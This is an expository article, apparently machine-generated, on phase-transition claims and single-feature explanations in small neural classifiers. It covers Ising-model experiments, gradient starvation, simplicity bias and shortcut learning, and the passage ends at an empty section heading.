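# Phase-transition claims and single-feature explanations in small neural classifiers

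## Small classifiers, features and claims of a critical threshold

A small neural classifier is a model with at most a few layers that turns an input into a score for one of two classes. The input may be a photograph, a message, a simulated magnet or the internal activations of a larger model. Such classifiers take little compute to train and are small enough to analyse part by part. Researchers in physics and machine learning tend to make two kinds of claim about them. The first is that the score switches abruptly when some quantity, such as temperature or the amount of training data, crosses a critical threshold. The second is that a single feature explains the classifier's behaviour, where a feature is a quantity computable from the input, such as the brightness of an image or the length of a text.

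### From input to score

Many of these classifiers have the form

q = sigmoid(w·h(x) + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the input and h(x) is a list of numbers computed from it. With no hidden layer, h(x) is the input itself or a feature chosen in advance. With one hidden layer, each entry of h(x) is the output of a hidden unit that computes its own weighted sum of the input and squashes it. The weights w set how much each entry counts, the bias b shifts the total, and the sigmoid squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The score q is usually interpreted as the probability that x belongs to class 1.

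Suppose a company sorts its mail into complaints (class 1) and thank-you notes (class 0) by length alone. Let h(x) be the length in hundreds of words, with w = 2 and b = −3. For a message of 230 words, 2 × 2.3 − 3 = 1.6, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.83.

The margin is the number before squashing, signed so that it is positive when the classifier is correct. The 230-word message has a margin of +1.6 if it is a complaint and −1.6 if it is a thank-you note.

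Training adjusts w, b and any weights inside h to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q for an example of class 1 and −ln(1 − q) for an example of class 0. The same message has a loss of 0.18 if it is a complaint and 1.78 if it is a thank-you note, so confident mistakes produce large losses. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on every example.

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a cutoff, usually q = 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two can differ widely. Suppose a classifier that detects complaints scores two complaints at 0.9 and 0.8 and two thank-you notes at 0.7 and 0.6. Its AUROC is 1 because every complaint scores higher than every note, but its accuracy is 50% because all four scores are above the cutoff and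 both notes are therefore labeled as complaints.

### Two separate claims

The claim that a system switches at a particular value of a control parameter is about the system under study. To support it, a researcher varies the parameter, averages q over many inputs at each setting, and looks for the setting where the average passes one half. Claiming that the classifier works by a single feature is a claim about the model, so it requires evidence from the model that q follows that feature and depends on little else.

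Either claim can hold without the other. The mail sorter uses a single feature by design, and its score passes one half at 150 words, but nothing happens to messages at that length. The threshold is just −b/w, so a different bias would move it. Conversely, imagine a classifier that separates photographs of an icy pond from photographs of open water. Water freezes at 0 °C, and the average score plotted against temperature may well pass one half there. Explaining the classifier by the pale colour of ice could still be a mistake, because the score could depend on snow along the bank or on a mixture of cues.

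Researchers do not know the answer to either question for most data, but they know both answers for one much-studied model of a magnet.

### The Ising model

Wilhelm Lenz suggested the Ising model to his doctoral student Ernst Ising as a simplified magnet. Ising solved the one-dimensional version, a chain, and found no phase transition at any temperature above zero. According to *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), he wrongly concluded from this that the model could not explain magnetism.

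The two-dimensional version behaves differently. It is a square grid with L sites on each side, and every site has a spin of +1 or −1. Each pair of neighbours contributes −1 to the energy if their spins agree and +1 if they disagree. At temperature T, in the usual units, a configuration with energy E occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). At low temperatures, most spins therefore point the same way. At high temperatures, the energy hardly affects the probability and the spins look random.

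The magnetization m is the average spin. A grid with 65% of its spins up and 35% down has m = 0.3. A cold grid is as likely to settle mostly down as mostly up, so physicists generally use the absolute value |m|. This is the order parameter, a measured quantity that distinguishes two phases and is typically near zero in only one of them.

Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, give the exact critical temperature that Lars Onsager obtained in 1944:

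T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

The magnetization of an infinite grid below T_c also has an exact formula, (1 − sinh(2/T)^(−4))^(1/8). The magnetization is 0.91 at T = 2, 0.78 at T = 2.2 and still 0.61 at T = 2.26, but it is zero from T = 2.269 upwards.

This collapse is a phase transition in the strict sense, meaning that the change becomes singular (a jump, a kink or an infinite slope) at a fixed value of the control parameter as system size grows without limit. In any finite system the measured averages stay smooth, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) points out when defining the term. On a 30 by 30 grid, for example, the average |m| falls steeply but smoothly near 2.269. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines a crossover as a rapid change that stays smooth even in the infinite-size limit. A phase transition and a crossover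 can look the same in a single finite system.

The Ising model is a good test-bed because researchers can compare a classifier's threshold with the known critical temperature, T_c ≈ 2.269, and its supposed feature with the absolute magnetization, |m|. They can also simulate as many labelled configurations as they need, at any temperature and grid size. The magnetization defines the two phases, but other quantities, such as the energy, also change quickly near T_c, so knowing the order parameter does not show which quantity a particular classifier uses.

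### Carrasquilla and Melko's experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, with a journal version in 2017. They fed raw spin configurations into a network with a single hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units and two output neurons, one for the low-temperature phase and one for the high-temperature phase. Training minimised the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. They used 1,000 configurations at each of 40 temperatures, half of them below the critical temperature T_c and half above, according to Carrasquilla's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Phases of Matter*. They labelled every configuration sampled below the known T_c as ordered and every one sampled above it as disordered, whatever the individual grid looked like.

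The network correctly classified 94% of new configurations on 10 by 10 grids and up to 99% on 40 by 40 grids. Some errors are unavoidable near T_c, because a small grid below that temperature can look disordered by chance.

Carrasquilla and Melko located the transition by averaging each of the two outputs over the test configurations at each temperature and finding where the two curves cross. If the outputs add up to one, the curves cross at one half. Their curves visibly cross there, but their paper does not state one half as its criterion, as *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (2024) points out. Kim and Kim later made the rule explicit in *Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality* (2018), defining the estimate as the temperature where the average output equals one half.

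A single grid size gives a crossing somewhat away from T_c. The journal version therefore used several sizes, from L = 10 to L = 60, plotted the crossing temperature against 1/L and extrapolated to 1/L = 0. This gave 2.266 ± 0.002, often written 2.266(2). *Phase Transition Study meets Machine Learning* (2023) states clearly that this estimate is for the infinite-size limit, not for any one curve. The estimate is about 0.14% below the exact value, or roughly one and a half error bars.

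Carrasquilla and Melko then applied the network trained on square grids, without retraining, to a triangular lattice, where each spin has six neighbours instead of four. The exact critical temperature there is 4/ln 3, about 3.641. The 2016 version reported 3.636 from a single size, L = 30. The journal version extrapolated from several sizes and obtained 3.65 ± 0.01. The earlier number happens to be closer, but a single grid size isn't enough to estimate how much of the error comes from the size of the grid.

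The square-lattice estimate is weaker evidence than its precision suggests, because the labels already contained T_c. Labels can produce a crossing even where the system has no transition. For example, the one-dimensional Ising chain has no transition at T = 1, but suppose every configuration below that temperature is labelled cold and every one above it hot. In a long chain, the average product of neighbouring spins is tanh(1/T), which falls smoothly as T rises and is about 0.76 at T = 1. A classifier that can compute this average could place its cutoff at 0.76, and its score would then pass one half at about T = 1. Longer chains would even make the curve steeper, because an average over more pairs is less noisy.

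This objection doesn't apply to the triangular result, because no label in the training data carried any information about 3.641. Another remedy is to train without configurations near the transition. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, trained only on configurations below T = 1.6 and above T = 2.9, and the output of the better of their two restricted networks crossed one half at T = 2.25 ± 0.25. That estimate is coarse, but the labels constrained it only to the range between 1.6 and 2.9.

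Carrasquilla and Melko also made the second kind of claim. *The Neural Network*, a news account from Perimeter Institute, where both had worked, presented the result as a network that can identify phase transitions. The paper also argues that the network does this through the magnetization, m. Part of the evidence is a toy model with three hidden units and hand-set weights, which depends on the input only through m. Its single free parameter is the value that |m| must exceed for a grid to count as ordered. The toy model classified configurations with high accuracy and gave 3.634 on the triangular lattice. When Carrasquilla and Melko trained a three-unit network from random weights, the input to each hidden unit became approximately linear in m. *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* (2018) reports similar behaviour in a separately trained network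 with 100 units, and Kim and Kim later matched the original accuracy with only two units.

The exact magnetization formula suggests why a cutoff on |m| does so well. On a very large square grid, |m| falls from about 0.6 to zero over the last 0.01 temperature units below T_c. Any cutoff in that range puts the crossing almost exactly at T_c, so the feature explains the threshold in this case. Magnetization also falls sharply at the triangular lattice's own critical temperature, so the same cutoff works there without retraining.

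An accurate threshold does not show that a network relies on the magnetization, because a network that relies on the energy can produce one too. Wetzel and Scherzer built networks that could look only at small patches of the grid before averaging. The version limited to single spins learned a function close to sigmoid(w|m| + b), where m is the magnetization. The version that saw pairs of neighbours learned a function close to sigmoid(we + b), where e is the average product of neighbouring spins, which is the energy per site with its sign reversed. The crossings were at 2.5 ± 0.5 for the magnetization network and 2.25 ± 0.25 for the energy network, so both ranges include the true value. The energy network was also a much better classifier, with a validation loss near zero, compared with 0.19 for the magnetization network.

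Carrasquilla and Melko's paper also contains the reverse case, in which there is good evidence that a network relies on a single feature but no phase transition above zero temperature. In the Ising gauge theory, the spins sit on the edges of the grid, and the lowest-energy states obey a local rule: the product of the four spins around every square is +1. A convolutional network, which scans the grid with small filters, separated these states from infinite-temperature ones with 100% accuracy. Tests on configurations that broke the rule, and on others that mostly kept it while disrupting larger patterns, indicated that the network relied on the rule alone. On a finite grid, the network's outputs still cross at a definite temperature, around where the first violations appear. This crossing marks a crossover, since the temperature falls to zero as the grid grows, as Dawid and colleagues note.

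### Strict and loose uses of "phase transition"

Outside physics, the term "phase transition" is now used much more loosely, often on little more evidence than an S-shaped curve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how the vocabulary "migrated" to neural networks, where training time, learning rate or model scale replaces temperature, and accuracy or a similar measure replaces magnetization. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) lists prominent examples. One is the appearance during training of induction heads, components of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. Another is grokking, in which a network begins to handle unseen examples long after it has memorised its training set. A third is the emergence of new abilities in larger models, though researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or depend on the metric.

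*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) objects that a phase transition in statistical physics is "not merely a steep curve", and that a grokking experiment usually has no built-in large-system limit. The book still allows the term if a statistic separates the memorising regime from the rule-learning regime and has some connection to the mechanism, and if the change in that statistic sharpens as width, data or compute grows. If only test accuracy changes, the apparent transition may be a property of the benchmark.

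Lavie and colleagues point out that proving how long a network takes to acquire an ability does not show that the change is a phase transition, because a crossover can have an equally well-defined timescale. Their model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, has both phase transitions and crossovers. With standard softmax attention, the ability to copy the previous symbol appears in a discontinuous jump at a critical amount of training data. With a simplified linear form, a continuous transition comes first, and copying then develops through a crossover that can still produce a visible drop in the loss.

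## How one feature comes to dominate during training

In the Ising model, magnetization and energy both separate the two phases, and Wetzel and Scherzer controlled which one a network could use by restricting its receptive field. Most classifiers have no such restriction, so when several features predict the label, training determines how much the classifier relies on each. One feature often ends up with nearly all the influence, even though others predict the label just as well.

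### A worked example

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, which are 3 and 1 for an example of class 1 and −3 and −1 for an example of class 0. Either number predicts the label perfectly, and they differ only in size. Logistic regression is a classifier with no hidden layer. Without a bias it has just two weights here, w₁ and w₂, and its margin is the same on every example:

m = 3w₁ + w₂.

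The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest, and gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps. Starting from zero, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = 3g and dw₂/dt = g, where g = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor g is the error signal, the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. Both rates contain the same g, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂ and the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. The larger feature contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the margin and the smaller one contributes w₂, so the larger feature supplies 90% of the margin throughout training.

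The margin grows at rate 10g, and solving for m gives m + e^m − 1 = 10t. The margin reaches 5 at t ≈ 15.2, when w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 0.5. If the smaller feature were the only input, its weight would follow w₂ + e^(w₂) − 1 = t and reach about 2.6 in the same time.

| Time | Total margin | Smaller feature's weight | Its weight if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
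| 15.2 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

At first the larger feature makes almost no difference to how the smaller one's weight grows, because the error signal is close to 0.5 with or without the larger feature. By t = 15.2 the error signal has dropped to 0.0067. In a classifier that had only the smaller feature, with the same weight of 0.5, it would be 0.38, or 56 times as large. The smaller feature is as informative as before, but the larger one has already removed nearly all the error that would have made the smaller one's weight grow.

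Growth never stops completely, but late in training m is close to ln(10t), so doubling the training time adds only about 0.07 to w₂. Alongside the larger feature, w₂ would take about 20 billion units of time to reach 2.6, compared with 15 units without it. For practical purposes the split is final. The classifier would make the same predictions without the smaller feature, and it would follow the larger one if the two disagreed.

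The 90% share comes entirely from the features' difference in scale. Measuring the smaller feature in units a third as large would change its values to 3 and −3, and the two features would contribute equally.

### Gradient starvation

The name for this effect, "gradient starvation", comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for the case where features that appear in many examples of a class slow the learning of features that appear in few. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) defined the term more generally in a paper first circulated as *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

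In their opening experiment, a slight shift in the data was enough to make a network rely on one feature. They first trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane whose two classes no straight line could separate. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes by a small gap. On the shifted points, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

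The formal definition applies to very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights throughout training. For each training example, Pezeshki and colleagues take the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and multiply it by the label, +1 or −1. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting matrix into perpendicular directions. Each direction counts as a feature j with a strength s_j, and the network's response z_j is the part of its margins that lies along that direction. Feature i starves feature j if

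dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where z_j* is the response at the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature j.

The main theorem covers two features in a network trained on cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. If the two features are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both, and feature 1 is stronger, then feature 1 starves feature 2. If every example contained only one feature, each feature would have its own error signal and neither could use up the other's. The proof relies on an approximation for weak coupling. Taken literally, the definition of a feature would count the pair in the worked example as one feature, since the two numbers never vary independently, but the shared error signal works in the same way.

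Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In their equations, this cancels the term that couples the features. They tested it on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the test condition to choose its settings, as they did for the methods they compared it with.

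The network still learned colour when trained with the penalty. On images with colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, about what a classifier that follows colour alone should score. But the network trained with the penalty was much less confident when predicting from colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it.

Whether starvation is harmful depends on the test data. *Gradient Starvation* borrows a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can reach zero loss by learning to find the arrows, which leaves almost no error signal for learning chess. This is a problem only if the test games have no arrows. When the dominant feature remains reliable, starvation may reduce overfitting by preventing the network from learning weaker features.

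### Simplicity bias

A feature can also come to dominate because it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single cutoff separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The paper's "5-slab" feature needs four, because it arranges the examples in five bands that alternate between the classes.

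One experiment used inputs with 50 coordinates. One coordinate was a linear feature, the other 49 were 5-slab features, and each could predict the label perfectly. To measure how much a trained network relied on a feature, the experiment replaced its value in each example with the value from another, randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its connection with the label.

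Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all 49 slab features at once had almost no effect, even on the distribution of scores before squashing. Shah and colleagues got the same result from a network with 2,000 hidden units when they raised the number of complex features to 249. Networks trained on the same amount of data without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the networks could learn the slabs.

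In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple linear feature less predictive than its competitors by adding noise to it, so that it could support at most 95% accuracy while each 7-slab feature still allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95% on new data and 50% when the linear feature was randomised. Their accuracy on the training data was above 98%, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that the linear feature misclassified, which would also have removed much of the remaining error signal. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help.

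The same paper proves a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The data contain one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many coordinates of pure noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of coordinates. The slab weights barely change from their starting values, even if the gap between the classes is much wider along the slab feature.

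The slab feature is always 0 in one class and equally often −1 and +1 in the other, so its average is zero in both. This suggests why the network is slow to start learning it. Changing a weight on the slab feature doesn't lower the loss until the hidden units have begun to specialise, whereas the linear feature lowers the loss from the first step.

Constructed datasets leave open whether the same thing happens with natural images, where nobody has defined the features in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, avoid naming features altogether. In their definition, a network has low-dimensional simplicity bias if there is a projection P onto a small number k of input directions that meets two conditions:

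- Combining the P part of one input with the remaining part of another almost always gives the same prediction as the first input alone.
- A new network trained only on the remaining part is about as accurate as the original, so the network left useful information unused.

Their theorem concerns inputs whose coordinates are independent given the label. Only one coordinate separates the classes linearly with a large enough gap, but at least one other separates them perfectly with a more complicated boundary. For a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and a standard initialisation, if gradient flow converges, it converges to a classifier that depends only on the linear coordinate, however many other useful coordinates there are. Every hidden unit ends up as a copy of one of two units, one for each class, and both depend on that same coordinate.

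Morwani and colleagues then trained one-hidden-layer networks on the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained image model computes for each picture. On one dataset, Waterbirds, which has photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, three directions accounted for most predictions. Replacing a picture's values along those directions with another picture's changed 36% of predictions, while replacing everything outside them changed 7%. A second network trained without the three directions reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the original.

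On the thousand classes of ImageNet, the subspace had 150 dimensions. This is small compared with 2,048 but far from a single feature, and none of its directions has to correspond to anything a person would name. The experiments therefore support the claim that the network depends on a low-dimensional subspace more strongly than they support explanations such as "the network looks at the background".

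The theorem also assumes that a straight boundary can separate the data. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a form of simplicity bias without any assumption about the structure of the data, by approximating the early dynamics of a network with small weights. The proof is too general to identify which features the network learns.

### Predictivity and availability

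Size and simplicity make a feature easier to learn but no more informative. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive than a competing "core" feature.

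The experiments used datasets generated from two hidden quantities, a shortcut and a core feature, mixed into inputs of 100 numbers. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. The main way to control availability was to multiply the shortcut by a larger factor than the core feature, much like the 3 and 1 in the worked example. Other experiments passed a feature through random nonlinear layers, which made it harder to recover.

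Some reliance on a shortcut is sensible because the shortcut carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier. They measured how closely the model's decisions followed the shortcut and subtracted how closely those decisions followed the core feature. From this difference, they subtracted the same difference for the optimal classifier. The result, which they call shortcut bias, is zero if the model uses the features in the best proportion.

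When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the models favoured the more available one, the shortcut. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the scale of the core feature produced a clear bias, which increased with network depth. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce one.

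This result seems to conflict with the worked example, where a linear model gave 90% of the margin to the larger feature, but the datasets differ. In the worked example, the two features always agree, so every split of the margin between them fits the labels equally well, and the features' scale determines the split. In the data used by Hermann and colleagues, the classes overlap and the features sometimes disagree, so one weighting fits the labels best. A linear model can reach that weighting at any scale, because a feature ten times larger needs a weight only one tenth as large to have the same effect. The result for linear models therefore does not apply to datasets in which a shortcut predicts the labels perfectly.

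Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of the contrast for very wide networks with two layers. They asked how sensitive a network's predictions are to the scale of each feature. In a linear network the sensitivity to both features is always equal. In a ReLU network it differs, and the sign of the difference is the sign of

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is the scale of a feature and μ increases with its predictivity. By this rule, a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. The formula says nothing useful about the size of the effect, however. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, after several approximations, so the proof is better evidence that a bias exists than that it matters. The experiments have to show that.

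Image classifiers can also favour more prominent features over more predictive ones. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On the Waterbirds dataset, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted.

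### The kernel account

A mathematical object called the neural tangent kernel offers one way to express availability for any network. For two inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. In most networks the kernel changes during training, but in the limit of infinite width, with suitable initial weights, it stays fixed.

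When the kernel is fixed, training changes the network's output along each of the kernel's eigenfunctions independently. An eigenfunction is a pattern of output over the data. Under squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. If the two features in the worked example varied independently, a linear network's kernel would have eigenvalues of 9 and 1, and the larger feature's error would shrink nine times as fast.

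*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies this to data that form clusters. For example, most water birds might appear over water and most land birds over land, with two small clusters of exceptions. The paper shows that, for a linear network, directions associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues. The shortcut corresponds to the large clusters, so the network learns it first.

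Learning a feature first does not guarantee that it dominates at the end, so they also calculated the final weights under squared-error loss. If the centres of the clusters are perpendicular to one another, the weight along the centre of cluster k has size

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, all at distance 1. If σ² is 0.1, the weights are 0.82 for a large cluster and 0.33 for a small one. If σ² is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.98. The imbalance after training therefore depends on the spread within the clusters as well as on their sizes.

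Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, and some researchers blamed the resulting pressure towards larger margins for shortcuts. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a penalty on large outputs, which removes that pressure. But Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows without limit, the relative weights of the features approach those obtained with squared-error loss, which still favour the large clusters. If the original loss is already squared error, the penalty doesn't change the relative weights at all. Similarly, in the worked example, a penalty on the output would stop the margin at a finite value, but the larger feature would still supply 90% of it.

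The improvement on coloured digits is compatible with this, since changing the weighting can help a great deal without removing the preference. The proof shows that the pressure for large margins is not the only cause.

The theory covers linear networks and idealised clusters. Lim and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 by measuring how closely a set of labels aligns with the top eigenvectors of the network's actual kernel. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images. A cleaner test used digits with a small patch in one corner as the shortcut, and enlarging the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels increased the alignment. The theory also leaves a tension unresolved, because moving a cluster's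 centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight. A large eigenvalue therefore does not always mean a large influence after training.

### A linear shortcut before an XOR signal

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network whose hidden units develop new features during training, a process that a fixed kernel cannot describe. Each input has d coordinates equal to +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither of these coordinates predicts the label by itself. The third coordinate is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a minority of examples. The share of these exceptions is λ, so a smaller λ means a stronger shortcut. The remaining coordinates are random.

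The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on fresh batches of examples. The theorem assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. With high probability, the trained network classifies almost every majority example correctly and almost every minority example wrongly, so it follows the shortcut on nearly all examples. This still holds after roughly enough training to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

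The proof divides training into three phases, whose lengths depend on d and the learning rate η:

1. **Alignment.** In about √(log d)/(η√d) steps, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. **Rapid growth.** For about log(log d)/η steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow by a constant factor per step, but they get an additional push that is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind.
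3. **Suppression.** For most of the remaining time, majority examples have large margins and produce little error signal. The shortcut grows more slowly, and growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small in the average margin.

The last phase follows the same pattern as the worked example, but in a nonlinear network. LaBonte and Muthukumar use "phase transitions" loosely, to mean the boundaries between successive stages of a training run.

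The result depends heavily on λ, the minority share. If λ stays constant as d grows, the network keeps making confident mistakes on a fixed fraction of the data, which continue to produce an error signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this case only for a simplified model of a single hidden unit. In that model, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 for λ = 0.01. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). Starting from 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time for λ = 0.1 and about 84 for λ = 0.01.

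Their simulations of full networks with 100 coordinates broadly agree. When the minority share was large enough, some hidden units eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, and the network classified both groups correctly. This case still lacks a proof. The theorem covers only a limited amount of training, so it does not rule out a network learning XOR if training continued.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already observed much of this in experiments with a wider range of logical rules for both the shortcut and the core feature. Simpler and more reliable shortcuts delayed the core feature for longer, and networks kept the shortcut in separate hidden units after learning the core feature. For one family of rules, whose parts build on one another, the network learned both features at the same time, so the order in the XOR theorem does not hold for every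 rule.

### Features that a network represents but barely uses

A classifier's output can follow a shortcut even if its hidden layers represent the core feature well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its test accuracy was 38.4% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the birds were on a plain grey background, the same network's accuracy for the harder type of bird was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey.

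That network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so it may already have had features for recognizing birds before it was trained on data containing the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. To test what the hidden layers had learned, they replaced the last layer with a logistic regression fitted on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. When the digit had matched the label in 95% or 99% of the original training pictures, the refitted network classified the harder image almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

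Shah and colleagues had used the same type of picture, but only with a digit that always matched the label. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed that worst-group accuracy was 0% in that case. Even so, the new last layer recovered the harder feature well when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing. It did much worse when the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or truck, which is far more complex than a digit.

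*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found a similar limit on a dataset that combined digits and photographs. With a perfect shortcut, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained without the shortcut. The network trained with the shortcut still separated broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, with 96.8% accuracy, so it mainly lacked the finer distinctions within them.

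These results fit the account based on error signals. An imperfect shortcut fails on some examples, which keep producing an error signal until the network learns the core feature or memorises them. The reliability of the core feature matters too. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows, in theory and in experiments on similar two-part pictures, that standard training learns the core feature well when it is much less noisy than the shortcut. When the core feature is noisier, training can make it harder to recover from the hidden layers than it was before.

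## Reducing a trained classifier to one feature

A network's output can depend on one feature even when its hidden layers contain several, so a single-feature explanation needs evidence from the trained model. Kim and Kim looked for a pattern in the weights of a network trained on the Ising model, built the smallest network with the same pattern, and checked whether that network still located the phase transition.

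### From 50 hidden units to two

The initial network had 50 sigmoid hidden units and was trained on square grids of up to 40 by 40 sites. The training data contained 1,800 configurations at each of 229 temperatures, and the loss included a penalty of adjustable strength λ on large weights.

When λ was above 0.001, many hidden units had almost the same weight on every spin, either all positive or all negative. A unit like this adds up the spins, so its input is proportional to the magnetization m. The other units had weights close to zero and contributed almost nothing.

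The reduced network therefore has just two hidden units, one that receives m and one that receives −m. Its score for the ordered phase is

q = sigmoid(4Λ[sigmoid(m − μ) + sigmoid(−m − μ)] − 2Λ).

Training adjusts only μ, which sets a cutoff on the magnetization, and the gain Λ, which sets how sharply the score changes around that cutoff.

The network needs two units because of the model's plus-minus symmetry. A cold grid can have m close to +1 or −1, so the score has to be high at both ends and low in the middle. The output of a single sigmoid unit can only rise or only fall as m increases. The sum of two mirror-image units has a dip at m = 0 and is the same for m and −m.

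For small m and for μ slightly above ln 3, the formula simplifies to

q ≈ sigmoid(⅜Λ(m² − m\*²)), where m\*² = 4(μ − ln 3).

A grid counts as ordered if |m| is greater than m\*.

As the grid size L increased, the trained values approached Λ ∝ L^(1/4) and μ − ln 3 ∝ L^(−1/4), as Kim and Kim had derived. The parameters scale this way because a finite grid still has some magnetization at the critical temperature. Its typical size falls as L^(−1/8), or about 8% each time L doubles, so its square falls as L^(−1/4). The squared cutoff has to shrink at the same rate to stay in the critical range, and the gain has to grow at the inverse rate to keep the score equally sensitive. In one of their tests, μ was ln 3 + 0.25L^(−1/4), which puts the cutoff at |m| = 0.70 on a 16 by 16 grid and 0.42 on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid. Between those sizes, the gain grows by a factor of 2.8.

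The two-unit network's estimate of the critical temperature, extrapolated to infinite lattice size, was 2.267(1), compared with 2.266(2) for Carrasquilla and Melko's 100-unit network and an exact value of 2.269. On the triangular lattice, the same trained network gave about 3.637, compared with 3.65(1) for the 100-unit network and an exact value of 3.641.

### Equal accuracy, different results on a second lattice

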